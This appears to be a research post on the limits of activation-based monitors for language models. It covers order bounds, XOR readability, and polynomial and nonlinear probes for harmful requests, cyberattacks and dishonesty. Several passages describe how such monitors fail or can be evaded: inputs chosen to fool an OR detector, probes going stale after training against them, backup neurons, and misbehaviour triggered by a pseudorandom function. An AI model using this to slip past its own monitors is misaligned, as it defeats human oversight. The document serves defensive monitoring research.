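A monitor may therefore have to read several neurons to detect a concept, even when the number of neurons per concept is low. In the grid, each neuron turns on for four ANDs, and sometimes when none of them holds. If at most two inputs are on, a monitor has to read two of an AND's three neurons to detect it reliably. If three inputs can be on, it has to read all three. In both cases the monitor only needs to add the outputs and apply a threshold, so sharing neurons increases how many it must read without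 making the concept nonlinear.

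## Why do trained networks depart from the bounds?

Trained networks break the assumptions behind the classical bounds. Many on-off patterns never occur, a few mistakes may be acceptable, and a layer can carry more than the raw inputs. Training also has no particular reason to find the smallest network that could work. Some of these differences put the true number of neurons below the bound, and others put it far above. (Earlier sections covered skip connections, graded units and superposition.)

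### When few neurons are on together

Suppose that at most v of the n neurons are ever on at the same time. Parity then has order v instead of n.

Minsky and Papert's proof still works, because reordering the neurons doesn't change how many are on. The averaged polynomial now only has to alternate in sign at the counts 0, 1, …, v, so its degree must be at least v, and degree v is enough.

If at most three neurons are active, one detector of order 3 counts the active neurons, subtracts 2 for every active pair and adds 4 for every active triple.

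| Neurons on | Active pairs | Active triples | Total | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | even |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | odd |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | even |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | odd |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 | even |

The detector works for a layer of any size, but it fails as soon as a fourth neuron comes on.

Parity also needs fewer hidden units when few inputs are on. With 1,000 inputs and at most ten on, the ten units [m ≥ 1] to [m ≥ 10] are enough, where m is the number of inputs that are on. Five are enough if the output unit also reads the inputs. If all patterns could occur, the first layer of a strictly layered network would need at least 40 units. That bound does not hold here because most edges of the cube join patterns that never occur.

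Ruling out patterns cannot raise the order or the hidden-unit count, since a detector that is correct on every pattern is also correct on any subset of them. But the support of parity can stay at 1,000, because any of the neurons may be among the few that are on. If a monitor reads only three fixed neurons, all three will usually be off.

How much this helps in practice depends on how sparse activity is in real networks. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the concepts in trained networks are sparse. Sparse concepts also don't guarantee sparse neurons, because one concept can activate many neurons.

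### When mistakes are rare

If two independent concepts are each present in 1% of inputs, then out of a million inputs, exactly one concept holds in 19,800 and both hold in 100. OR differs from XOR only when both concepts hold, so a monitor that uses OR to detect XOR makes 100 mistakes, an error rate of 0.01%. Allowing these mistakes reduces the order from 2 to 1.

However, all 100 mistakes occur when both concepts hold. Suppose the concepts are two warning signs, where one alone requires a routine check but both together require an immediate stop. If the monitor uses OR to select the routine cases, it also selects all 100 urgent ones. This pattern is not visible in the overall accuracy of 99.99%. Anyone who can choose the inputs could make both concepts hold every time, and the monitor would then always be wrong. A second threshold on the same sum, at 1.5, would find the urgent cases.

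Rarity helps only if few neurons are active at once. If 1,000 independent neurons are each on 1% of the time, an average of ten are on at once. The chance that an odd number are on is (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰)/2, which is within one in a billion of a half. OR then matches parity only half the time, and the best single threshold on the number of active neurons matches it about 56% of the time.

### XORs that a linear probe can read

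The XOR of two concepts also becomes linear if the layer contains a neuron for their AND, like the hidden unit in Rumelhart and colleagues' network. Training can produce such a neuron when the task requires the XOR, but language models may also represent XORs that have no apparent use.

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Sam Marks (January 2024) set out to refute a suggestion of this kind by Rohin Shah. He used about 3,000 statements on which country a city is in. Each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and half contained "not". He ran them through LLaMA-2-13B, an open language model, and trained linear probes on the residual stream at layer 14. The probes could tell almost perfectly whether a statement had exactly one of two features, starting with "Alice:" and containing "not" (the XOR of the two). Linear probes for XORs were also perfect or nearly so in every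 other case he tried.

If the layer had stored only one direction for each concept, a linear probe for XOR could have been right on at most three of the four combinations, or 75% of a balanced dataset. A small interaction between the concepts is enough to get past this limit. Let A be the change in the activation vector when only the first concept holds, and B the change when only the second holds. Suppose the change when both hold is A + B + δ, where A, B and δ are at right angles to each other. The probe can then read AND along δ and subtract it twice from the sum of the two concepts, which gives XOR. But if δ is a tenth as long as A and B, the probe needs 20 times as much weight along δ as along A or B, and it amplifies any noise in that direction by the same factor.

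Marks and his readers suggested several origins for such an interaction.

- The same attention heads may help to compute both concepts. (An attention head is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens.) A head that serves both may then contribute less to each when both hold.
- The model may track many other concepts that each correlate slightly with the AND, and a probe can add these up. Marks thought this the likeliest explanation.
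- Some XORs are useful in their own right. For example, the XOR of "is true" and "contains not" gives the truth of the statement without the "not".
- Random nonlinear units may produce the interaction by accident. Hänni and colleagues proposed this on the basis of their theorem about layers with random weights.

A control experiment on LLaMA-2-13B suggests that XORs are not readable in it purely by accident. Marks shuffled the weights within each part of the model and repeated the test. Probes could still detect "starts with Alice" and "contains not", but probes for their XOR were at most 75% accurate. In a reader's experiment with small random networks, XORs became readable only when the input contained many copies of each concept. XORs may therefore become readable by accident when a network stores its concepts very redundantly, but in LLaMA-2-13B their readability depended on training.

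Later tests gave weaker results. One reader used a different model and 100,000 Amazon reviews. Probes for the two separate concepts, the name at the start and the sentiment of the review, were over 90% accurate, but the probe for their XOR reached 75% at most. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller language model, other readers found XOR probe accuracy above 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. The original dataset had only 2,400 training statements for 5,120 coordinates, so a linear probe could fit almost any labels, and only its accuracy on the held-out statements counts as evidence.

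A network trained on the board game Othello is a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), linear probes made many errors when predicting whether each square was empty, black or white, while probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. Linear probes succeeded once researchers labelled each piece by whether it belonged to the player about to move. A piece is black if either it belongs to the player about to move or it is white's turn, but not both. Its colour is therefore an XOR of these two facts, and the network had not made that XOR linearly readable. The order of a concept can thus depend on how we define it, even when two definitions describe the same board.

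When an XOR is linearly readable, its order in that layer is 1 instead of 2, so a probe can be simpler than the bound suggests. The network still has to compute the XOR nonlinearly in an earlier layer. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) locates this step in small transformers that learned Rule 150, which sets each grid cell's next state to the parity of the cell and its two neighbours. After the first layer, probes could partly recover the neighbouring cells but predicted the parity no better than chance. After the second layer, they predicted the parity with 98.4% accuracy.

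Readable XORs could also mislead probes for simpler concepts. A probe for a trained on data in which b never holds could learn "a XOR b" instead, because the two are identical on that data. They have opposite values whenever b holds. Newgas suggests that probes usually learn a because standard training penalises large weights, and reading a takes smaller weights than reading an XOR. In his network for computing ANDs, the absolute values of the readout weights add up to about 13 for a single input and about 27 for an XOR. Marks's probes fit this explanation only in part. A probe for truth trained on the "Alice" statements also worked on the "Bob" statements, but one trained on statements without "not" transferred less well to those with it.

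### Random mixing in the prefrontal cortex

Neuroscientists had already found a biological version of this effect. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) studied neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Many of these neurons respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task, a property called mixed selectivity.

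A task with two colours and two shapes has four average activity patterns, one for each combination. If each neuron's response is the sum of a response to colour and a response to shape, these patterns form a parallelogram, no matter how many neurons there are, so XOR is not linearly separable. Adding a neuron that responds only to blue squares moves one corner out of the plane, and the four points then form a tetrahedron. A flat boundary can separate any group of its corners from the rest, so all 16 concepts that can be defined on the four combinations are linearly separable.

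Similarly, c combinations of task variables need c − 1 dimensions for every concept defined on them to be linearly separable. According to Shi and colleagues, Rigotti's team enlarged the population of recorded neurons by resampling and found that its activity then reached the maximum dimension. A simulated population with the same noise but no mixing stayed below the maximum.

Random nonlinear mixing lowers the order to 1 but can take far more neurons than necessary. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, so making every concept on them linear takes at least 1,023 neurons, and with 20 variables it takes over a million. A network that computes only the parity of ten variables needs just ten hidden units. The random layers of Hänni and colleagues avoid this growth only because few concepts are active at once and each AND has just two inputs.

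Real prefrontal neurons are not purely random mixtures either. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, found that models with fixed random connections explained only part of the recorded selectivity. The models matched the recordings better when the researchers adjusted the connections with a rule inspired by Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together.

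*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) followed the mixing as two macaques learned an XOR. The animals saw a colour and then a shape, and only two of the four combinations led to a reward. The team recorded 376 neurons, starting with the first session. At first, linear decoders could read the colour, the shape and their XOR, as random mixing predicts. By the last of four learning stages, colour and shape were harder to read, while the XOR was as readable as before. The share of the variation along a single direction rose from 47% to 58%.

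In the team's models, a population specialised for XOR needs fewer neurons for a stable readout than a randomly mixed one, and noise affects it less. Such a population also represents the XOR in the same way for both colours, so a decoder trained on one colour works on the other. Random mixing does not guarantee this. In this experiment, at least, learning moved the representation from a general format towards the one the task required, which needs fewer neurons.

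### What training finds first

Many concepts are very hard for a network to learn even when it is large enough to compute them. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks to compute the parity of k out of n inputs, without specifying which k. A network needs at most k hidden units for this, but training first has to find the right inputs.

With random inputs, the parities of two different sets are uncorrelated, so a network that computes the parity of only k − 1 of the k inputs is still right just half the time, no better than guessing. There are 27,405 possible sets of four among 30 inputs, and 41 billion among 1,000.

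The experiments used 10, 20 and 30 inputs (n), k from 2 to 4, 15 network designs and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination of these settings, there was at least one learning rate at which at least a fifth of the training runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as n^O(k), which is close to a known lower bound for methods that learn from noisy statistical averages, including gradient descent under standard noise assumptions. Most networks showed no visible progress for a long time and then improved suddenly.

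The network was making progress during the plateau because the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight, is slightly different for the relevant inputs. If we write each input as 1 or −1, parity is the product of the k relevant inputs. The gradient for the weight on input i depends on the average of parity × xᵢ over the patterns that activate the unit.

- If input i is relevant, its two factors cancel and leave a product of k − 1 inputs.
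- If input i is irrelevant, the result is a product of k + 1 inputs.

When k is small compared with n, a unit with random weights tends to correlate more strongly with products of fewer inputs. The weights on the relevant inputs therefore get a slightly stronger signal, which builds up over many steps. This signal shrinks roughly like n^(−(k−1)/2), so distinguishing it from sampling noise takes about n^(k−1) examples. With 1,000 inputs, a parity that depends on one more of them takes about 1,000 times as many examples to learn.

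Training favours parities of few inputs, which have low order. If a network has learned a concept from data without intermediate help, a detector for that concept probably needs to combine far fewer neurons than in the worst case. But if a task requires the parity of many inputs, the hidden-unit bound greatly understates the difficulty of learning it, because training may never find the small network that would work.

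Transformers have an extra problem with concepts that are sensitive to every input, like parity. An attention head outputs a weighted average over tokens. If it weights 1,000 tokens equally, changing one of them moves the average by at most a thousandth of its range. Michael Hahn used this effect in 2020 to show that for many transformers with fixed weights, the gap between the outputs for odd and even inputs shrinks as the input gets longer. Hahn and Mark Rofin argued in 2024 that even when suitable weights exist, small changes to them destroy the computation, so training tends towards less sensitive functions.

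Parity becomes much easier when a model writes out intermediate results. The model can write down the parity after each input, which turns one concept of order n into a series of XORs of order 2. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in 2025 that transformers can solve parity efficiently with this kind of chain of thought. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (2025) shows that small transformers can learn parities of a few inputs.

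Small parities can also be used to test whether a network has learned a rule or only copies similar examples. Changing one input always changes the parity, so a learner that copies the most similar example gets every new pattern wrong. Two of the Rule 150 transformers got all the held-out cases right. A polynomial fitted to the models' outputs had large weights on the products of two and three cells, as a concept of order 3 requires.

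### More neurons than the minimum

Networks also tend to use more units than a task needs, partly because spare units make training easier. Barak and colleagues trained networks with k, 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units on the same parities. The larger networks learned with every batch size tested, but those with k units learned reliably only with batches of at least 16 examples.

Networks may spread a computation over all their units even when a separate unit for each concept would work. Newgas's network had enough neurons to give each of its 4,950 ANDs its own, yet every AND used all the neurons. The usual penalty on squared weights encourages this. A readout weight of 1 on a single neuron has a penalty of 1. If 100 neurons carry the same signal, a weight of 0.01 on each produces the same output with a total penalty of 0.01. Spreading the readout also reduces independent noise by a factor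 of ten.

Language models also seem to spread their computations across many neurons. The subject–verb agreement circuit that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B has about 200 neurons, although the verb's form depends mainly on one yes-or-no fact, whether the subject is plural. The model also has to find the subject, so not all of these neurons are redundant.

Redundancy raises the number of neurons a network uses but can lower the number a monitor has to read. If 100 neurons carry the same signal, reading any one of them may be enough. Someone who switches off a few of them and sees no change in the network's behaviour could wrongly conclude that those few play no part.

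Some concepts span several dimensions because of their structure. In some language models, the activations for the days of the week form a circle. Moving an activation along the circle changes the model's answer to questions such as "What is two days from Monday?" in the expected way. Shi and colleagues also cite counterexamples to the claim that networks represent every concept as a single direction.

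A circle can represent the seven days of the week in two dimensions instead of seven. But a linear probe can then separate only neighbouring days from the rest, which covers 44 of the 128 possible sets of days. It can separate "Saturday or Sunday", for example, but not "Monday or Thursday". If each day had its own direction, a linear probe could separate all 128 sets. Sharing two dimensions therefore reduces the number of neurons needed for storage, but makes some concepts nonlinear.

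### Readable but unused

A probe can find a concept that the network doesn't use to produce its output. The clearest evidence comes from a task whose formula suggests what the intermediate steps should be. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained three small transformers to give the digit in position D of a number N written in base B. The formula is to divide N by B^D, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B. For example, both digits of 255 in base 16 are 15. The models were right on 99.83% of new combinations of number and base.

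At the token that gives D, linear probes recovered B^D almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variation in N/B^D, whereas a linear fit to the raw values of N, B and D explained only 25% and 50%, respectively. These results are weaker evidence that the models followed the formula than they appear, because probes could also recover much of this information from untrained networks, which suggests that random mixing had made it readable.

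Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions read from the D token. They ran the model on one problem but replaced what those positions read from the token with the corresponding information from another problem. If the output used N/B^D from this token, swapping in information from a problem with a different N or B should have changed the answer.

| What differed in the other problem | Kept the original answer | Gave the other problem's answer |
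|---|---|---|
| Only N | 100% | – |
| Only B | 100% | – |
| Only D | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions took only D from the token, even though N/B^D was linearly readable there. A wider search found mostly separate routes for N, B and D, which came together near the output. A fifth of the candidate attention connections were enough for 93.4% accuracy, so the rest were largely unnecessary.

A bound on order applies to any probe that reads the concept, whether or not the network uses it, but a bound on hidden units applies to the network only if it computes the concept. A network that reaches the right output in another way may never compute the concept, so it can have far fewer hidden units than the bound. Even when a probe needs few neurons, the network's own computation may use many more.

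The same split appears in language models for concepts that matter to safety. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced the components behind linear probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in two models, one of them Llama-3.2-1B. Removing components that affected only the probe made its score collapse but almost never changed the model's output. Removing components that affected only the output changed what the model wrote in every case but barely moved the probe's score, so a probe can fail to detect a change in the model's behaviour.

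## What do the bounds mean for monitors in use?

Which bound limits a monitor depends on how many neurons it reads and how it combines them.

| What the monitor reads | Bound that applies | What the bound rules out |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 1-wise indistinguishability | Any advantage, if that neuron behaves the same in positive and negative cases |
| A small set of k neurons, combined in any way | k-wise indistinguishability | Reliable detection of a concept of order above k on every mix of cases |
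| A weighted sum of all neurons | Order 1 | Being right on every pattern, if the order is 2 or more |
| Products of up to k neurons, over the whole layer | Order k | Being right on every pattern, if the order is above k |
| All neurons, through a multilayer classifier | Hidden-unit count | Computing the concept with too few units |

The bounds are strictest for monitors that read only k neurons. If the concept's order is above k, the duality theorem shows that these monitors do no better than chance on some mix of cases. For a probe that adds up neurons or products over the whole layer, the bounds guarantee only that it makes a mistake on at least one pattern, which may never occur.

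The bounds restrict multilayer classifiers the least. The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini have hidden layers of 100 units. Even for the parity of 4,096 neurons, the slicing bound requires only about 80 threshold units in the first layer, and it doesn't apply to graded units like those in the Gemini probes.

A monitor can also read several layers, since a concept that is nonlinear in one layer may be linear in a later one. The linear monitor in *Telling FIBS* (2026), designed to detect sabotage and deception, has a separate probe on each of six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model.

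### The cost of higher-order terms

A linear probe on 4,096 neurons has one weight per neuron. If we raise the order, the number of weights grows very quickly.

| Neurons per product | Number of products | Storage at two bytes per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 8 kB |
| 2 | 8.4 million | 17 MB |
| 3 | 11.4 billion | 23 GB |
| 4 | 11.7 trillion | 23 TB |

A probe with a weight for every pair of neurons is still practical, but one with a weight for every triple has more weights than a language model with eight billion parameters. Keeping only 100 neurons reduces the count to 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, but we have to know which 100 to keep.

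*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the neurons and restricts the polynomial instead. For each degree above 1, the probe has 64 terms, each of which raises a weighted sum of all the neurons to that power. In Gemma 3 27B, whose layers have 5,376 coordinates, this reduces the number of weights in a degree-5 polynomial from about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ to 1.4 million.

Restricting the probe to 64 quadratic terms limits what it can represent. For two on-off neurons, (x₁ + x₂)² = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, so one squared sum and a linear correction give one product. A sum of 64 products on separate pairs of neurons therefore uses all 64 terms, while an unrestricted quadratic probe could include 2,688 separate pairs.

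### Polynomial probes for harmful requests

Oldfield and colleagues trained their probes on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to deceive a classifier. It has 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts. The probes take as input the activations from one layer of a language model, averaged over the prompt's tokens. The team trained a linear probe first, froze its weights, then trained the quadratic terms, and continued this way up to degree 5.

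A monitor built like this can stop early, computing the linear score first and adding the next degree only while its estimated probability of harm stays in an uncertain middle range. In the experiments, stopping early often performed as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe. But if the linear score is confidently wrong, the monitor never computes the higher terms. A very strong belief signal in the lie monitor could cause this mistake.

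The table gives F1 scores on the test prompts. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags. The last two columns compare degree 5 with the linear probe, first on validation prompts held out from the training collection and then on the test prompts.

| Model | Linear | Separate quadratic probe | Degree 5 | Gain, validation | Gain, test |
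|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.86 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.57 | 1.85 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 88.05 | 0.76 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 84.48 | 2.08 | 1.24 |

The gains are small, and on Qwen3 they almost disappeared on the test prompts. The quadratic probe achieved nearly all of the improvement on Gemma and beat the degree-5 probe on Llama, so only gpt-oss-20b shows much sign of a benefit beyond degree 2. Scores on Gemma levelled off as the degree increased to 10.

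The choice of layer can matter as much as the probe's degree. The Llama figures in the table come from layer 16. At layer 12, which had the best validation scores in a wider search, the linear probe reached 84.62, higher than the degree-5 probe at layer 16. The degree-5 probe at layer 12 reached 84.78.

Higher-degree terms helped more with some kinds of harm and some new datasets than with others. On Gemma, degree 5 raised accuracy by almost 10 percentage points for prompts about individuals' private information and for prompts involving social stereotypes. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts of which about 7% are toxic, the Gemma probes' F1 rose from 46.3 with the linear probe to 57.7 with degree 5, and the share of harmless prompts flagged fell from 12.5% to 8.0%. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the gain was only 2.8 points.

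The ToxicChat result is the best evidence here that a nonlinear gain can carry over to new data, but it doesn't establish a higher order. Both probes used a fixed threshold of 0.5 and flagged far too many prompts, so a stricter threshold might also have improved the linear probe. The datasets also use different definitions of harmful content.

No small group of neuron pairs seems to account for the quadratic part. For one clearly harmful prompt, the strongest pairs each added about 0.005 to a total score of 18.11.

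### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect cyberattack requests and tested them on data that differed in kind from the training data, including prompts of around 900,000 tokens. In their overall error rate, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting weights and kept the one with the best validation score.

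| Transformation of each token | How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear | Highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Multilayer | Attention-weighted mean | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Multilayer | Highest attention-weighted mean in a short window | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |

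The linear probe in the first row misses nearly every long attack, mainly because it averages scores over the whole prompt and less because it lacks nonlinear terms. If 100 of 900,000 tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is about 0.0001 and the maximum is 1. Taking the highest moving average lets a linear probe catch almost all the long attacks but also causes many false alarms. The multilayer probe in the third row misses most long attacks because it still averages over the whole prompt.

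The best design differs from the first row in both its transformation and how it combines tokens, so its gain of 3.5 percentage points doesn't measure the value of nonlinearity alone. Taking a maximum over tokens is nonlinear even when each token's score is linear.

The team also compared probes on the open model Gemma 2 9B, using 12 public datasets. It measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The median was 0.975 for attention probes and 0.944 for logistic regression, a standard linear method. The gap ranged from zero on political news to 0.11 on a dataset of moral judgements.

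### Linear and nonlinear probes in training

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a team from ETH Zurich and Tübingen used probe scores to train models to be less harmful and more honest. They compared linear probes with probes that first apply a layer of ReLU units. They also compared single probes with sets of 16 that flag a token if any probe in the set does. They kept updating the probes as the model changed.

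To measure honesty, they put Qwen3-14B under pressure to contradict its stated beliefs on 100 prompts, and counted how often it didn't.

| Probes used in training | Honesty |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| One linear probe | 0.63 |
| 16 nonlinear probes | 0.70 |
| 16 linear probes | 0.75 |

The linear set did best, but it beat the nonlinear set by only five prompts. A set of linear probes is itself a nonlinear monitor, because flagging when any of 16 thresholds is exceeded takes a hidden layer of 16 units and an OR. Two such probes are enough for XOR. The improvement over a single probe may therefore come from having several thresholds, without any need for nonlinear features. For harmfulness, all four designs achieved similar trade-offs between safety and usefulness.

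Newly trained linear probes could still detect both concepts afterwards. Their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values before training, and 0.93 or higher on an independent dataset for each concept. But on the prompts that test honesty under pressure, a dishonesty probe reached only 0.73 even before the training, and 0.69 to 0.72 after it. Changing the dataset thus reduced the linear probe's performance far more than adding nonlinear terms has improved it in most of these comparisons.

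When the team did not update the probes, the activations moved across the old boundary while the model kept complying with harmful requests. New linear probes still separated harmful from harmless text, so a linear monitor can stop working even when the concept remains linearly readable.

### Other comparisons

Nonlinear probes perform only slightly better than linear ones in two medical studies. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares a linear probe for truthfulness with a network of 128 hidden units. Averaged over four models and four writing styles, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.741 and the network's was 0.763. On held-out facts, the network's average gain was 0.037, but the confidence intervals were clearly separated in only one of the 16 combinations of model and style.

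In *MedProb* (2026), on questions about medical images, using a small network changed accuracy from 81.3% to 80.9% on one model and from 81.4% to 81.6% on another. A measure that weights every class equally fell by 4.8 and 11.0 points respectively, so the extra flexibility did some harm.

Nonlinear probes give a clearer gain when predicting whether a model will answer correctly. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes that make this prediction before the model starts writing. On one task, with gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a nonlinear one 0.76. But when predicting the exact success rate, the nonlinear probe deteriorated more than the linear one at high effort. With ordinary decoding, nonlinear probes added little or nothing.

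Nonlinearity can also matter more for measuring a concept's strength than for detecting its presence. Shi and colleagues discuss two rarely active features that share one dimension. If one raises the activation and the other lowers it, a linear readout can explain at most half of the variation in each, while a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly. A simple threshold can still detect either feature when the other is inactive.

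### Monitors limited to a few neurons

Small sets of neurons can carry useful information. Arora and colleagues studied questions that require a model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons that represented the state, and changing their activity changed the model's answer.

The usual ways of choosing neurons favour linear concepts. *NeST* (2026) describes a method that trains a linear probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts and keeps the neurons with unusually large positive weights. If a concept is the XOR of two neurons and all four combinations of their values are equally common, the probe gives both a weight of zero, so this method would discard the two neurons needed to detect the concept.

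Testing all 8.4 million pairs in a layer of 4,096 neurons would avoid this problem, but if each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, about 420,000 unrelated pairs will pass. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) corrects for multiple tests, but for single neurons rather than pairs. It first screens neurons with a linear probe for whether the model refuses or complies, then checks which of them affect that behaviour.

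The same method repeatedly switches off the neurons it has found and searches again, because backup neurons can take over their role. A monitor built only on the first set could therefore miss cases where the backups have taken over.

### Representing a detector and learning one

A bound on order or hidden units concerns whether suitable weights exist, but training also has to find them from a limited number of examples. Kramár and colleagues had this difficulty even with linear probes. Their own linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814 on the public datasets where logistic regression reached 0.944. This gap is about four times the one between logistic regression and the attention probes, and they attributed it to training settings they had chosen for much larger probes.

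More flexible probes need more data. A full quadratic probe on 4,096 neurons has a weight for each of 8.4 million pairs of neurons, while the Gemini probes had only 3,175 training examples. With so many weights and so few examples, a probe could fit almost any labels, so a perfect training score would not show that it had learned the concept. Restricting the weights helps, but the degree-5 probe for Gemma still has about 20 weights for each training prompt.

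Some detectors may be impossible to learn in practice even with plenty of data. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that if a pseudorandom function decides when a model misbehaves, no polynomial-time probe can predict the misbehaviour noticeably better than guessing, under a standard cryptographic assumption. For a probe that reads activations, the argument must also assume that the activations don't make the answer easy to read. A model that computes the function must have the secret key in its weights, so one of its neurons could carry the answer in a form that a linear probe could read.

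### Two readings of the evidence

The bounds suggest caution about monitoring neurons individually, because a concept can be present in a combination of neurons while each neuron's activity looks normal. Normal activity in individual neurons is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. However, linear probes already achieve most of the available accuracy for harmful requests, medical questions and instructed lies, which suggests that concepts of high order are rare in practice.

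These readings can both be right because they concern different monitors. Suppose a concept raises the activity of each of 4,096 neurons by 5% of a standard deviation, and the noise in each neuron is independent. A monitor on one neuron then ranks a positive case above a negative one 51% of the time, while a monitor that sums all the neurons does so 99% of the time. The concept is almost undetectable from any single neuron, even though it has order 1. Weak signals spread over many neurons are probably a more common reason to distrust single-neuron alarms than parity-like concepts are.

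The evidence that missing higher-order terms rarely cause errors is strongest for broad concepts with many labelled examples. On WildGuardMix, the degree-5 probes still made most of the linear probes' errors, and both kinds scored 9 to 13 points lower on test prompts than on validation prompts. Missing higher-order terms therefore explain few of the errors there.

Researchers mostly test concepts they can already name and label, often at a layer they chose because probes work well there. Average scores also barely reflect rare combinations, such as lies that make up 1% of cases.

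### Measuring a concept's practical order

We can estimate what order a concept needs in practice by fitting probes of degree 1, 2 and 3 to the same activations. For comparison, the figures below give the highest accuracy each probe could reach on concepts of known order, assuming that every combination of a concept's parts is equally common and that the layer stores each part as a separate on-off signal.

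| Concept | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two parts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| XOR of two parts | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity of three parts | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |

A real layer may already contain the interaction that makes an XOR linearly readable. If it does, a probe of degree 1 can exceed 75% accuracy.

1. Collect examples of every combination of the concept's parts. For the lie monitor, these are belief and assertion together, each without the other, and neither. Rare combinations need enough examples to be scored separately.
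2. Train the linear probe carefully at several layers, then freeze it and add quadratic and cubic terms, as Oldfield and colleagues did. Give each degree the same effort in tuning, and repeat the training with different random starting weights.
3. Add a control with squares of single neurons but no products of different neurons. With graded neurons, a gain at degree 2 may come from the squares alone, which would not mean that the monitor has to read neurons together.
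4. Train the same probes on an artificial XOR of two easily readable concepts and on randomly shuffled labels. If the quadratic probe can't learn the XOR, its failure on the real concept tells us little. Success on held-out examples with shuffled labels would reveal a leak between the training and test data.
5. Compare the probes on held-out examples and on a dataset from a different source. The practical order is the lowest degree beyond which errors no longer fall by a meaningful amount, fixed in advance, on both.

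The test set must be large enough to show a difference in accuracy. With 1,700 prompts, one percentage point is only 17 prompts, and many of the gains above are about that size. The result also depends on the layer, the data and the restrictions on the polynomial. Even if accuracy stays flat from degree 1 to degree 3, that doesn't rule out a concept of order 4.
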